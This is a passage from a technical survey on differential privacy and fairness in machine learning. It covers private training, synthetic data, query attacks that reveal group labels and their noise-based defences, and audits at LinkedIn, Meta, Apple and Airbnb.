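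They calculated the bound for logistic regression at ε = 1, with sex as the sensitive attribute. With about 1.5 million census records, privacy could change the measure of demographic parity, which compares each group with the whole population, by at most 0.26 percentage points. With 182,000 records from CelebA, the bound was 9.8 points. If everything else about the census data stayed the same, the bound for 10,000 people would be about 31 points, too loose to reassure a small lender. The changes they measured in experiments were considerably smaller.

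The guarantee requires a *strongly convex* training objective, under which there is a single best model and other models score steadily worse the further they are from it. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights qualifies, but neural networks generally don't, so the bound doesn't contradict the MNIST results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's network had 431,000 weights and was trained on about 55,000 images, so √p ÷ n was several thousand times larger than for the census model.

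The bound also limits only the difference between the ordinary and private models. If the ordinary model in the loan example has a gap of 20 points, a private version trained on enough data will have nearly the same gap, so privacy noise can't make a model of this kind much fairer.

### Whether tuning removes the effect

Most early studies chose settings such as the learning rate for an ordinary model and then reused them for a private one. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argue that this made private models look unnecessarily bad, because DP-SGD works best with different settings. They searched separately for the best private and ordinary models, across a wide range of network designs and settings, on five datasets that included Adult, Compas and LSAC. In most cases, the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and precision (the share of favourable predictions that are correct) were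 either smaller for the tuned private models than for the ordinary ones or negligible for both.

They selected models by AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks people with favourable outcomes above the rest. They kept sex and race as inputs because removing them lowered the AUC considerably. Because the models use these inputs, the result doesn't carry over directly to US lenders.

Demelius and colleagues tested the claim on six datasets at ε = 5. They compared private models that reused the ordinary model's settings with private models tuned separately for accuracy. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six datasets, and tuning recovered some of the loss each time. The effects on the accuracy gap between groups were much less consistent.

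| Dataset and groups | Did reused settings widen the accuracy gap? | Did tuning narrow it? | After tuning, did uniform scaling narrow it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Yes | Yes | No |
| LSAC, sex | No | Yes | No |
| Compas, sex | Yes | Yes, to the ordinary model's level | No |
| Employment records, difficulty seeing | No | No | No |
| CelebA, glasses | Yes | No | Yes |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 8 | Yes | No | Yes |

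Tuning completely removed the effect on the accuracy gap only for Compas. For the employment records, it improved none of the fairness measures. Demelius and colleagues reanalysed the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues and found that private models with reused settings had significantly larger AUC gaps on only two of the five datasets. The other three showed no clear widening of this gap for tuning to remove.

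Uniform scaling also performed worse than in its designers' tests, which is consistent with the view that it is a form of DP-SGD with a different clipping limit and learning rate. It still helped on the two image datasets, perhaps because Demelius and colleagues tried no clipping limit above 1. A higher limit might have had the same effect on those datasets.

They still recommend tuning. With reused settings, some private models were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, while others were far worse. Among well-tuned private models, those with similar accuracy tended to have similar accuracy gaps between groups. Choosing a model by accuracy alone therefore achieved most of the available improvement in fairness without requiring anyone's group label.

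### Why the choice of measure matters

A gap in one measure may not appear in another. In Adult, private training with reused settings widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUC gap. For the employment records, it widened the AUC gap but not the accuracy gap.

This can happen because AUC depends on how a model ranks people, while accuracy depends on where they fall relative to a cut-off. Suppose private training lowers every credit score in group 1 by 30 points. The ranking within group 1 doesn't change, so neither does its AUC. But a lender with a fixed cut-off will reject more of the group's members who would have repaid, and an audit based only on AUC would miss this.

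A narrower gap may also mean that the model has stopped being useful. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces figures by Pannekoek and Spigler for logistic regression on Adult. With a privacy budget of 0.1, the demographic parity gap fell from 15.8 to 8.8 points, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate and left no gap.

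### An example from health care

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, report a similar failure on MEPS, US medical survey data covering 15,830 people. They trained differentially private random forests instead of DP-SGD models and kept the settings from ordinary training. The table shows how many percentage points privacy changed accuracy for each group in two versions of the experiment.

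| Group | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| White people who used a lot of care | −33 | −38 |
| Other people who used a lot of care | −25 | −32 |
| White people who used less care | +5 | +7 |
| Other people who used less care | +2 | +3 |

In the second version, the private model identified fewer than 5% of heavy users of care in either racial group. It predicted low use for almost everyone, so it became more accurate for people who did use less care. A hospital that used this model to offer extra support would miss nearly all the patients who needed it.

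The model would look fair by the standard of equal opportunity, because both groups' true positive rates are below 5% and the gap between them must therefore be below 5 percentage points. Overall accuracy would not show the problem clearly either, because most people are not heavy users. Tuning the private model might have helped, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Whether privacy protects groups equally

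The privacy budget sets the same worst-case limit for everyone, but people's actual exposure can differ greatly. At ε = 10, the limit allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to about 22,000, so one group can be much easier to attack than another without breaching the guarantee.

Researchers measure exposure with *membership inference attacks*, which are attempts to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. These attacks usually exploit models' smaller errors on their training examples. Suleymanov and colleagues found that members of small groups were generally easier to identify. They explain this by showing that, under simplifying assumptions, one record's influence on the model's predictions for its own group is inversely proportional to the group's size. A record in a group of 50 would therefore have 100 times as much influence as one in a group of 5,000.

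In MEPS, private training reduced the attacks' success to about 50%, no better than guessing, in every group. Protection was less even in Compas at ε = 3 and ε = 5. Suleymanov and colleagues combined private training with five methods for improving fairness. White defendants with favourable outcomes had near-complete protection with only one of these at ε = 3 and none at ε = 5. The same group lost up to 49 points of accuracy, while the other groups stayed protected.

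Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured exposure more precisely. They trained many models, each on a different random subset of the records, then attacked the models using a separate threshold for each record to decide whether a model had trained on it. They scored exposure as twice the attack's percentage success rate, minus 100, so guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 100. The table shows the difference in exposure between the most and least exposed groups at ε = 10.

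| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with limits based on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Law students | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Faces | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

DP-SGD narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The remaining differences are fairly small, but they are group averages, so a few individuals could still be much more exposed. The conclusion also depends on the attack. On MNIST, older attacks that use the same threshold for many records suggested that DP-SGD slightly widened the difference.

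The last column shows Yang and colleagues' method, which sets a lower clipping limit for groups with more influence on training because those groups tend to be more exposed. This conflicts with the remedies for uneven accuracy loss. Uniform scaling preserves the influence of long gradients so that the model can learn about the groups that produce them, whereas the exposure-based method reduces that influence so that the model retains less information about those groups. Yang and colleagues report that their method did not make outcomes less fair, but it reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94.5% to 92.6% and requires group labels.

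*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) proposes judging a privacy budget by the burden it places on each group. This could matter because, in the MEPS results, private training protected everyone about equally well against the attacks, but almost all the burden fell on people who used a lot of care.

### Synthetic data

Instead of a single model, a data holder may want to share records that outsiders can analyse as they like. These can be *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. A program that generates synthetic data can memorise and reproduce real people's records, so the data are private only if the generator protects them. Private synthetic data come from a generator that satisfies differential privacy. The data holder can then produce any number of records without using more of the privacy budget, though this does not settle whether the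 law treats them as anonymous.

A data holder can make private synthetic data in two common ways. It can count how many people have each combination of characteristics, add noise to the counts, and generate artificial records in the resulting proportions. It can also train a neural network with DP-SGD to generate records, but uneven accuracy loss can then affect the generator too.

Counting works well when there are only a few characteristics. The loan data need only four counts, one for each combination of group and decision. But 20 yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations, so most counts would be zero and the noise would overwhelm the rest. Generators therefore usually keep only some relationships, such as those between certain pairs of characteristics, and fill in the others by assumption.

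Those assumptions can remove a disparity. Suppose two groups of loan applicants have the same distribution of incomes, but the lender approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. A generator preserves how income relates to group and to approval, but not how group relates to approval. In the synthetic data, the lender approves 56% of each group, and the 20-point gap disappears.

Noise can also distort the size of small groups. A noised count can be negative, and data holders often replace negative counts with zero. At ε = 0.2, the noise in each count has scale 10, and this correction adds an average of five artificial people to every empty combination, or about 5,000 people across 1,000 empty combinations. If they are spread evenly over groups and decisions, and the errors in the other counts cancel out, group 1's share grows from 20% to 30% and the gap in approval rates shrinks from 20 to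 12 percentage points.

According to Santana de Oliveira and colleagues, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro found that private synthetic data could widen or narrow the differences between groups, both in their share of the records and in the accuracy of models trained on the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, as cited by Suleymanov and colleagues, found that private synthetic data could maintain overall accuracy but often made results less fair for minority groups.

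An audit that uses only synthetic records measures how a model treats the generator's artificial population, which can be very different from how it treats real people. Generating more records doesn't reduce this difference. With a million records from the example above, the auditor would report a 95% interval of about 11.8 to 12.3 points, although the true gap is 20. Auditors can't correct for this as they can for randomised response, because they rarely know how the generator has changed the relationship between groups and decisions.

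The problem is worse if a lender trains and audits its model on the same synthetic data. If the generator has removed a pattern that affects group 1, the model can't learn it and the audit can't show that it is missing. Synthetic data are safer for developing software and trying out models. Before relying on them for conclusions about fairness, the data holder should compare the approval and error rates in the synthetic records with rates computed from noised totals of the real ones.

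### A procedure for private training

A data holder can use the following steps to find out whether private training has harmed a group:

1. **Set aside part of the privacy budget for tuning.** If the data holder simply adds up the cost of every run, 384 runs at ε = 5 come to ε = 1,920. Private search methods, which reveal only the best setting, have a much lower cost, though Demelius and colleagues describe them as still immature. Tuning on similar public data costs nothing.
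2. **Tune the private model and an ordinary baseline separately.** Reusing the baseline's settings can exaggerate the harm from privacy, while a poorly tuned baseline can hide it. The search should include several clipping limits, since the best one depends on the data. The baseline has no privacy protection, so it should never leave the data holder.
3. **Compare the two models group by group.** The comparison should cover approval rates, true and false positive rates and accuracy, and should show each group's results as well as the gaps. It should also include a model that gives everyone the most common answer. A private model that does no better has learned very little, even if its gaps are small. Publishing these figures, or using them to decide which model to release, uses more of the privacy budget.
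4. **Repeat the training with different random seeds.** In Pannekoek and Spigler's results, the private model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.8 points and its demographic parity gap one of 8.1 points. With five runs, the average gap would still have a standard error of 3.6 points. The data holder should report the worst run as well as the average, because applicants and patients will encounter only one of these models. It should also choose that model at random, or charge the budget for picking the best one.

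## Auditing: answering fairness questions without revealing anyone's group

A compliance team can keep applicants' groups to itself and tell the modellers only the demographic parity gap of each model they submit. Exact gaps for two similar models can reveal one applicant's group, even though each gap is a single number about thousands of people. Adding noise to the answers prevents this. The noise reduces accuracy very little if the team answers a few questions about large groups, but the loss grows quickly with more questions or smaller groups.

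### How two answers reveal one person's group

Suppose a modeller at the lender wants to know the group of an applicant whom the current model rejects. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) describes a simple attack. The modeller asks for the current model's gap, then for the gap of a second model that makes the same decision about everyone except that applicant.

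In the loan example, the first answer is a gap of 20 points. Approving one more member of group 0 raises that group's approval rate by 1/8,000 and widens the gap to 20.0125 points. If the extra applicant is in group 1, that group's rate rises by 1/2,000 and the gap shrinks to 19.95 points, so the direction of the change reveals the applicant's group. One lender that Black and colleagues studied limited its modellers' runs because someone who tried 150 versions might work out the group data. Two versions are enough to reveal one person's group. The two models are almost equally accurate, so the compliance team has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

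Rounding the answers doesn't reliably stop the attack. If the team rounds to a tenth of a point, the modeller can approve extra applicants one at a time until the answer changes. An increase means the last applicant belongs to group 0, and a decrease means they belong to group 1.

Hiding which group the gap favours doesn't prevent the attack either. Hamman and colleagues show that the modeller can still sort everyone into two groups without knowing which is which. The modeller can then work out everyone's group from one person's known group or from knowing which group is smaller. Questions about equal opportunity expose fewer people, because only those with a favourable true outcome affect the answer.

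### Recovering everyone's group

The modeller knows whom each model approves, so each exact answer gives an equation whose only unknowns are the applicants' contributions to the gap. Each contribution is 1/8,000 for a member of group 0 and −1/2,000 for a member of group 1. With n people, answers for n − 1 suitably different models are enough to identify everyone's group, because the last person's group follows from the group sizes, so 9,999 queries are enough for the lender's 10,000 applicants.

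If one group is much smaller than the other, far fewer queries may be enough. Hamman and colleagues use *compressed sensing*, a method for reconstructing a long list of numbers from relatively few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The number of queries then grows in proportion to

N × log(n/N)

where N is the size of the smaller group.

They tested this on Black and white people in the Adult dataset, about a tenth of whom were Black. They made the models by adding small random amounts to one model's predicted probabilities. The average accuracy of 40 such models was 86%, with little variation. The table shows how accurately the attack identified people's race, averaged over the two groups, where guessing would score 50%.

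| People in the test data | Queries | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

Some lenders generate thousands of candidate models when they look for a less discriminatory one. If a compliance team reported each model's exact fairness gap, the modellers could get enough information to reconstruct the group labels of a whole test set, even if they were searching in good faith.

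The attack requires the modellers to know how each model treats each person in the test data. A compliance team can therefore make the attack much harder by testing on people whose records the modellers have never seen. Hamman and colleagues caution that a separate test set may not represent the people the model was trained on. A modeller who knows that someone is in the hidden set, and knows that person's features, could still target them.

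### Noise scaled to the dataset

The standard remedy is to add Laplace noise scaled to the largest change that one person could make to the answer in any dataset. If one group had only two members, moving one of them could change the gap between the groups' approval rates by 50 points. At ε = 1, the noise would therefore have a scale of 50 points, which makes the answer useless to a lender with a 20-point gap.

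In the lender's own data, one person's group can change the gap by at most

1/2,000 + 1/8,001 = 0.06 percentage points

The compliance team can't simply scale the noise to this figure, because the figure depends on the group sizes, and therefore on which group each person belongs to. With very small groups, moving one person to another group could change the amount of noise enough for an observer to notice.

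*Smooth sensitivity* is a compromise between the two. It considers every dataset that the team could reach by changing people's groups, but gives less weight to those that need more changes. For m queries, Hamman and colleagues calculate it as

S = largest value, over k, of e^(−kβ) × [m ÷ (L + k + 1) + m ÷ (N − k)], with β = ε ÷ (6m)

Here L and N are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, and k is the number of people who would have to move out of the smaller group. The only values of k that matter are 0, which is the real dataset, and N − 2, which leaves two people in the smaller group. For one query to the lender at ε = 1, the second case requires 1,998 changes, and its weight of e^(−333) is practically zero, so S is 0.06 points.

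The team then adds 6S ÷ ε times a random number from a Cauchy distribution. Half of the lender's answers would be within 0.4 points of the truth. But the Cauchy distribution occasionally produces huge values, so about one in 100 answers would be wrong by more than 24 points. Hamman and colleagues also give a version with Laplace noise, which avoids most of these extreme errors but satisfies only (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

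They compared their method with worst-case noise on the Adult data, at total privacy budgets (ε) of 5, 10 and 100. For 40 queries about 100 people at ε = 10, the average error was 1.2 points with their method and 23.7 with worst-case noise, and the attack did no better than guessing against either. At ε = 100, the errors fell to 0.07 and 2.8 points, but the attack identified 67% of labels with their method and 47% with worst-case noise.

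These errors are much smaller than the paper's formulas imply. With about 10 Black people in a sample of 100, half of the answers at ε = 100 should be off by more than 27 points with smooth sensitivity and more than 14 points with worst-case noise. The researchers probably scaled the noise or measured the error differently. Their results are therefore a poor guide to choosing a privacy budget and weak evidence that smooth sensitivity helps when groups are this small. Its advantage is much clearer for a group of 2,000.

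### Releasing counts instead of gaps

A simpler solution is to add noise to counts and let the modellers calculate the gap. The lender's modellers already know that their model approves 5,600 people and rejects 4,400. They need only the number of group 1 members among the approved (800) and among the rejected (1,200). Changing one person's group changes only one of these counts, by one, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count is enough for ε-differential privacy, however small the group.

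At ε = 1, this noise typically moves the lender's gap by 0.06 points, while chance variation in who applies moves it by 1.2 points. The next table shows each method's median absolute error, in percentage points, when the lender divides a total budget of ε = 1 equally among several models.

| Method | 1 model | 12 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with worst-case noise | 35 | 420 | 1,700 |
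| Gap with smooth sensitivity and Cauchy noise | 0.4 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Noised counts | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Noised counts do best because one person can change a count by at most one, whereas one person can change a gap by much more, since calculating it involves dividing by a group size that might be tiny. Hamman and colleagues did not include noised counts in their comparison.

The same noise has a much larger effect when groups are small. The table below shows typical errors in percentage points for groups of different sizes among 10,000 applicants, using noised counts and a total budget of ε = 1. The lender approves 40% of the group and 60% of everyone else.

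| Members of the group | Error from chance | Noise, 1 model | Noise, 12 models | Noise, 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | Unusable |
| 50 | 6.9 | 2.0 | Unusable | Unusable |

One set of counts is enough to answer several fairness questions. If the team also knows who repaid, it can release four counts of group 1 members, one for each combination of decision and outcome. Each person still appears in only one count, so the noise in each count stays the same. At ε = 1, the modellers can calculate the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, with typical errors from noise of about 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 points. Answering the three questions separately would split the privacy budget between them.

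When there are many models, accepting a small δ helps because it allows Gaussian noise, for which the error grows with the square root of the number of models instead of the number itself. With δ = 1/100,000 and a total ε of 1, the lender could measure 100 models with a typical error of about 2 points each, compared with 6 points for Laplace noise.

### Rationing a year of model versions

Suppose the lender tests models on the 10,000 applicants in the example and allows a total of ε = 1 for the year. Its modellers build 50 versions. If the compliance team measured them all, each would get ε = 0.02, and noise would typically move each measured gap by 3.1 points.

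Choosing the version with the smallest measured gap would then mostly mean choosing the one whose noise happened to lower the measurement most. If all 50 versions had a real gap of 20 points, the chosen version would typically show a gap of about 12. The lender would believe it had removed almost half of the disparity, although the real gap would still be 20 points.

The lender can get more from the same budget by asking fewer questions:

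1. Each quarter, the modellers choose two candidates, using accuracy and other checks that need no group data.
2. The compliance team measures each candidate at ε = 0.05, with a typical error from noise of 1.3 points.
3. The team measures the version that the lender intends to release again at ε = 0.15, with new noise. The typical error is now 0.4 points, and this measurement isn't biased by the earlier choice.

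Each quarter uses ε = 0.25, for a total of 1 over the year. The lender should then test on new people, because the information already released about the earlier ones still counts toward their privacy loss.

Privacy budgets add up only across answers about the same people. If the lender also audits its decisions every month, and nobody applies twice, it can use a budget of ε = 1 for each month's applicants. With 833 applicants a month, a fifth of them in group 1, the privacy noise would typically move the gap by 0.8 points, and chance would move it by 4.2. But if each monthly report covered the previous 12 months, every applicant would appear in 12 reports, which would have to share one budget.

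Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, in *Eyes Off My Data*, suggest setting one privacy limit for all the queries in a month instead of one for each query. This is clearly better, but a person's total privacy loss also depends on how long their data remain available. Someone whose data are available for 90 days from mid-January could be part of queries in four calendar months, so a monthly limit of ε = 1 would allow a total of ε = 4.

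### LinkedIn's encrypted audits

LinkedIn audits its ranking systems by race through a protocol between two of its own teams. As Osoba and colleagues describe it, a testing team holds the group data and a product team holds the model's scores and outcomes. The protocol has five main steps:

1. The testing team randomises the self-reports that about 6% of US members have given, using ε = 4.5. It combines them with BISG estimates for other members, so that each member has a probability of belonging to each of six groups.
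2. It slightly lowers most probabilities above 0.825, so that a near-certain value doesn't give away that a member reported their race.
3. Each team encrypts its member IDs, and the other team encrypts them a second time. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so the teams can match their records without revealing the IDs.
4. The product team encrypts its scores in a way that still allows addition. The testing team weights the encrypted scores by the race probabilities and adds them up for each group.
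5. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individual members.

LinkedIn rejected a simpler design that would have randomised the self-reports once and stored the results. Osoba and colleagues objected to keeping a lasting table that linked members to racial labels, some of them deliberately false. However, a stored label uses a member's privacy budget only once. If LinkedIn draws new noise for every audit, three audits use a total of ε = 13.5, and anyone who saw all three labels could usually tell the member's true label. The design therefore depends on encryption and deletion to keep the labels hidden.

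The noise also protects only the self-reports. LinkedIn adds no noise to the final results, so a product team that ran two almost identical audits could learn something about one member's race probabilities. To prevent this, LinkedIn requires legal approval and a minimum number of people, and forbids some measurements. The damage would be limited for most members, because their probabilities come from their surname, their location and public census tables.

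Osoba and colleagues report two audits. In one, they audited a system that ranks members, comparing Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else. They found no significant sign that the system ranked either group too low in the top six ranks. In the other, they audited a system that recommends items to members and found no significant difference in recommendation quality among the six racial groups.

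These results are only weak evidence that the systems are fair. When surname and location reveal little about race, weighting by probability shrinks the measured gap, and LinkedIn's confidence intervals don't allow for errors in the estimates. In the recommendation audit, every group's score was below 80% of the score for the system's full test population. Osoba and colleagues think this is most likely because the audit left out members outside the United States and in certain states.

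The encrypted calculation seems reliable. In a test on artificial data with known answers, its results were correct to within 0.0003. But testing and debugging the protocol took at least ten times the resources needed for a comparable system run by one team.

### Meta's noised advertising counts

Meta uses noised group counts to steer its advertising as well as to audit it. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, the company agreed to make the audience of each housing ad more like the pool of people eligible to see it. Under the settlement, the mismatch is the share of an ad's *impressions*, or showings, that would have to move from one group to another to make the two match. If women make up 50% of the eligible pool but receive 60% of the impressions, the mismatch is 10%. Of the ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a mismatch of 10% or less by gender, and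 81% by estimated race.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta adds noise. After every batch of impressions, Meta adds noise to the count of impressions each group has received. If the noised counts show a mismatch, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more people in one group or fewer in another. Meta also adds noise to the figures it gives the settlement's outside reviewer. It has not disclosed the batch size or ε.

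To test the system from outside, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of ads, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure gender. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on, although the ads were for products such as hair care, golf and education. For race, the mismatch was above 10% in all 18 ads without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it. For gender, it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

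Part of this improvement may come from how Imana and colleagues measured it. They didn't know Meta's target for each group, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system switched on. This estimate makes those ads look close to the target even if Meta's real target was different. The results still show that the system changed who saw the ads and made the racial mix more consistent.

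With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six pairs of hair-product ads, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. An audit that measured only the mismatch would count this as a success. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a credit or employment ad, categories to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system, the racial mismatch stayed above 10%.

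The settlement's measure has other gaps. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so a platform could meet a target of balancing 81% of ads while leaving most impressions unbalanced.

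### Apple's opt-in checks and Airbnb's anonymity rules

In 2022, Apple introduced IDs in Wallet, which lets people in some US states keep a digital copy of their driving licence or identity card on their phone. Apple asks users to share details such as their age range and sex so that it can check whether set-up works equally well for different groups. Villeneuve and colleagues report that sharing is optional, that users can opt out at any time, and that Apple uses the data for 90 days.

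The analysis runs on people's phones, which send results to Apple to combine. Differential privacy is meant to stop Apple or the state from learning about individuals. The paper doesn't give a value for ε or specify whether each phone adds its own noise. It aimed to identify good practice with the help of 38 experts, not to judge how well Apple's checks work. Apple supplied the details of the case and is a founding partner and funder of the Partnership on AI, which published the paper.

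Villeneuve and colleagues recommend adding the noise on each phone, so that users don't have to trust the company. They also want the privacy budget to suit the people most at risk of harm, who often belong to small groups. These recommendations conflict. In one of their examples, 20 of 500 people belong to a religious sect. If each phone randomised its answer at ε = 1, the estimated size of the sect would typically be wrong by about 21 people. If a trusted data holder added noise to the total instead, the estimate would typically be wrong by about one. Keeping data for longer would bring in more members of small groups, but it would also expose each of them to more queries.

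Airbnb uses anonymity rules instead of differential privacy. According to Osoba and colleagues, its Project Lighthouse measures differences between groups in how often hosts accept bookings. An outside organisation estimates guests' demographics, and the data must satisfy *k-anonymity* and *p-sensitivity*. Under k-anonymity, every record matches at least k − 1 others on the features that could identify someone. Under p-sensitivity, each set of matching records contains at least p different values of the sensitive attribute.

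These rules add no random noise to the measured gap, but merging or removing records to satisfy them can distort the results, especially for people with rare combinations of features. They also set no general limit on what someone can infer. A set of ten matching records with nine people from group 1 and one from group 0 satisfies both rules for k = 10 and p = 2, yet anyone who knows that a person is in that set can be 90% sure that the person is in group 1. If Airbnb published exact results before and after one guest joined the data, the difference could reveal that guest's estimated group.

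### What an audit report should state

A reader needs to know how much noise a noised gap contains to interpret it. The table shows what the lender might publish after its first quarterly audit at ε = 0.15, if the noise added 9 to one count and subtracted 6 from the other.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy budget | ε = 0.15 for this audit and 0.25 so far this year, out of 1, for each applicant's group |
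| Noise | Laplace noise of scale 6.7 in each count of group 1 members |
| Noised counts | 809 approved and 1,194 rejected members of group 1 |
| Approval rates | 59.9% for group 0 and 40.4% for group 1 |
| Gap, with 95% interval | 19.5 points (17.0 to 22.1) |
| Four-fifths ratio, with 95% interval | 0.67 (0.63 to 0.71) |
| Groups too small to judge | Any with fewer than about 190 members |

The intervals account for both the noise and chance variation in who applies. The minimum group size is set so that the interval extends no more than 10 percentage points either side of a group's approval rate. Without noise, about 90 members would be enough. The report should list the groups the auditor couldn't judge, because otherwise readers may assume that the lender treats those groups fairly.

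A minimum based on a group's share of the data doesn't ensure a reliable result. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, and Tomar notes that its rules allow auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Two percent of 10,000 applicants is 200 people, which would be just enough for the lender's audit, but 2% of 1,000 applicants is only 20. The law also requires auditors to state the number of people whose group is unknown, which is just as important in a private audit.

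Tomar proposes a nine-item standard for audits with incomplete group data. Several items also apply to private audits, such as stating which models the auditor compared, how the auditor chose between them, and the results for each combination of attributes. The standard doesn't cover the privacy budget or the noise, so an auditor would have to report those too.

One of the nine items is a baseline for how much a result changes when nothing important has changed. When Tomar hid some or all of the group labels, the audit recommended a different method for reducing bias in 37% of cases. Rerunning the audit with all the labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled records, altered the recommendation in 54% of cases, so the 37% alone doesn't show that hiding labels had a serious effect. A private audit needs a similar baseline for its noise. The auditor can simulate this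 baseline from the published noise scale without using any of the privacy budget.

The report should also give each group's results alongside the gap, because the gap can narrow while accuracy falls for the worst-served group. In Tomar's experiments, a method that sets separate cut-offs for each group narrowed the gap in equalized odds between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-served combination both fell by 13.3 points.

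### How noise can hide or invent a failure

Suppose a group has 200 members among 10,000 applicants, and the lender approves 60% of everyone else. To pass the four-fifths rule, the lender must approve at least 48% of the group. It fails if it approves 90 members (45%) and passes if it approves 102 (51%).

With noised counts at ε = 0.1, the audit would give the wrong answer about a quarter of the time in either case, passing a lender that broke the rule or failing one that met it. At ε = 1, the noise would almost never change either result. A lender should therefore not be able to choose ε after seeing the result, or repeat the audit until it passes and publish only that result.

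Noise can also make a fair model look unfair if the audit reports only the size of the gap, not its direction. When the real gap is zero, noise pushes the measured gap above or below zero equally often, and these errors cancel out over many audits. If the auditor drops the sign, every error looks like a disparity. Meta's measure of mismatch has this problem because it adds up differences without their signs. When an ad has few impressions and the real mismatch is small, noise will tend to make the measured mismatch too large.

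Whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a failure is a policy decision. If it counts as a pass, a lender benefits from adding more noise or testing fewer people. Requiring the whole interval to be above 0.8 removes that incentive, but many fair lenders with few applicants from some groups would fail. A regulator could instead set a maximum width for the interval in advance, and require the lender to collect more data or use more of its privacy budget if the interval is wider.

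### Checking a figure without seeing the data

The reviewer in Meta's settlement mainly checked arithmetic. Every four months, Meta sent it counts with noise added for each housing ad. The reviewer recalculated the mismatch and compared the results with the targets. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it had little ability to check whether the counts were true. Meta also proposed and paid the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent.

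Keeping ε secret makes the problem worse, because a company can blame any discrepancy on noise. If the company publishes ε, an auditor can calculate how large a discrepancy noise could plausibly cause. At ε = 1, for example, Laplace noise changes a count by more than 10 people about once in 22,000 times, so a difference of 50 people needs another explanation. Publishing ε doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds even if everyone knows how the noise works.

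An auditor can also run independent tests, as Imana and colleagues did with their paired ads. An auditor could recruit 1,000 volunteers from each group who agree to share their group and financial details, and ask the lender for the model's decision on each. The auditor could measure the gap between the groups with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, without using the lender's group data. But the volunteers would have to resemble the lender's real applicants, and the auditor would need to check that the lender used the same model for volunteers and applicants.

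A regulator could check the lender's counts directly by submitting test applications that the lender can't tell apart from real ones. If 50 of them list group 1, the lender's noised total for that group should rise by about 50. With ε = 1 for each set of counts, noise would typically change the increase by only about three people. The test would show whether the lender counts people correctly, but not whether it treats real applicants fairly.

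Cryptography can provide stronger checks. The regulator in *Blind Justice* could test an encrypted model for fairness and later confirm that the lender was still using the same model. The servers in *PrivFairFL* generate the noise inside the encrypted calculation, so no single server can choose a favourable value. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require companies to certify that they have applied differential privacy correctly. Certification would prove that a company had added the right noise, but not that its group data are accurate. If Meta's estimates of people's race are wrong, a certified calculation will still give the wrong mismatch.
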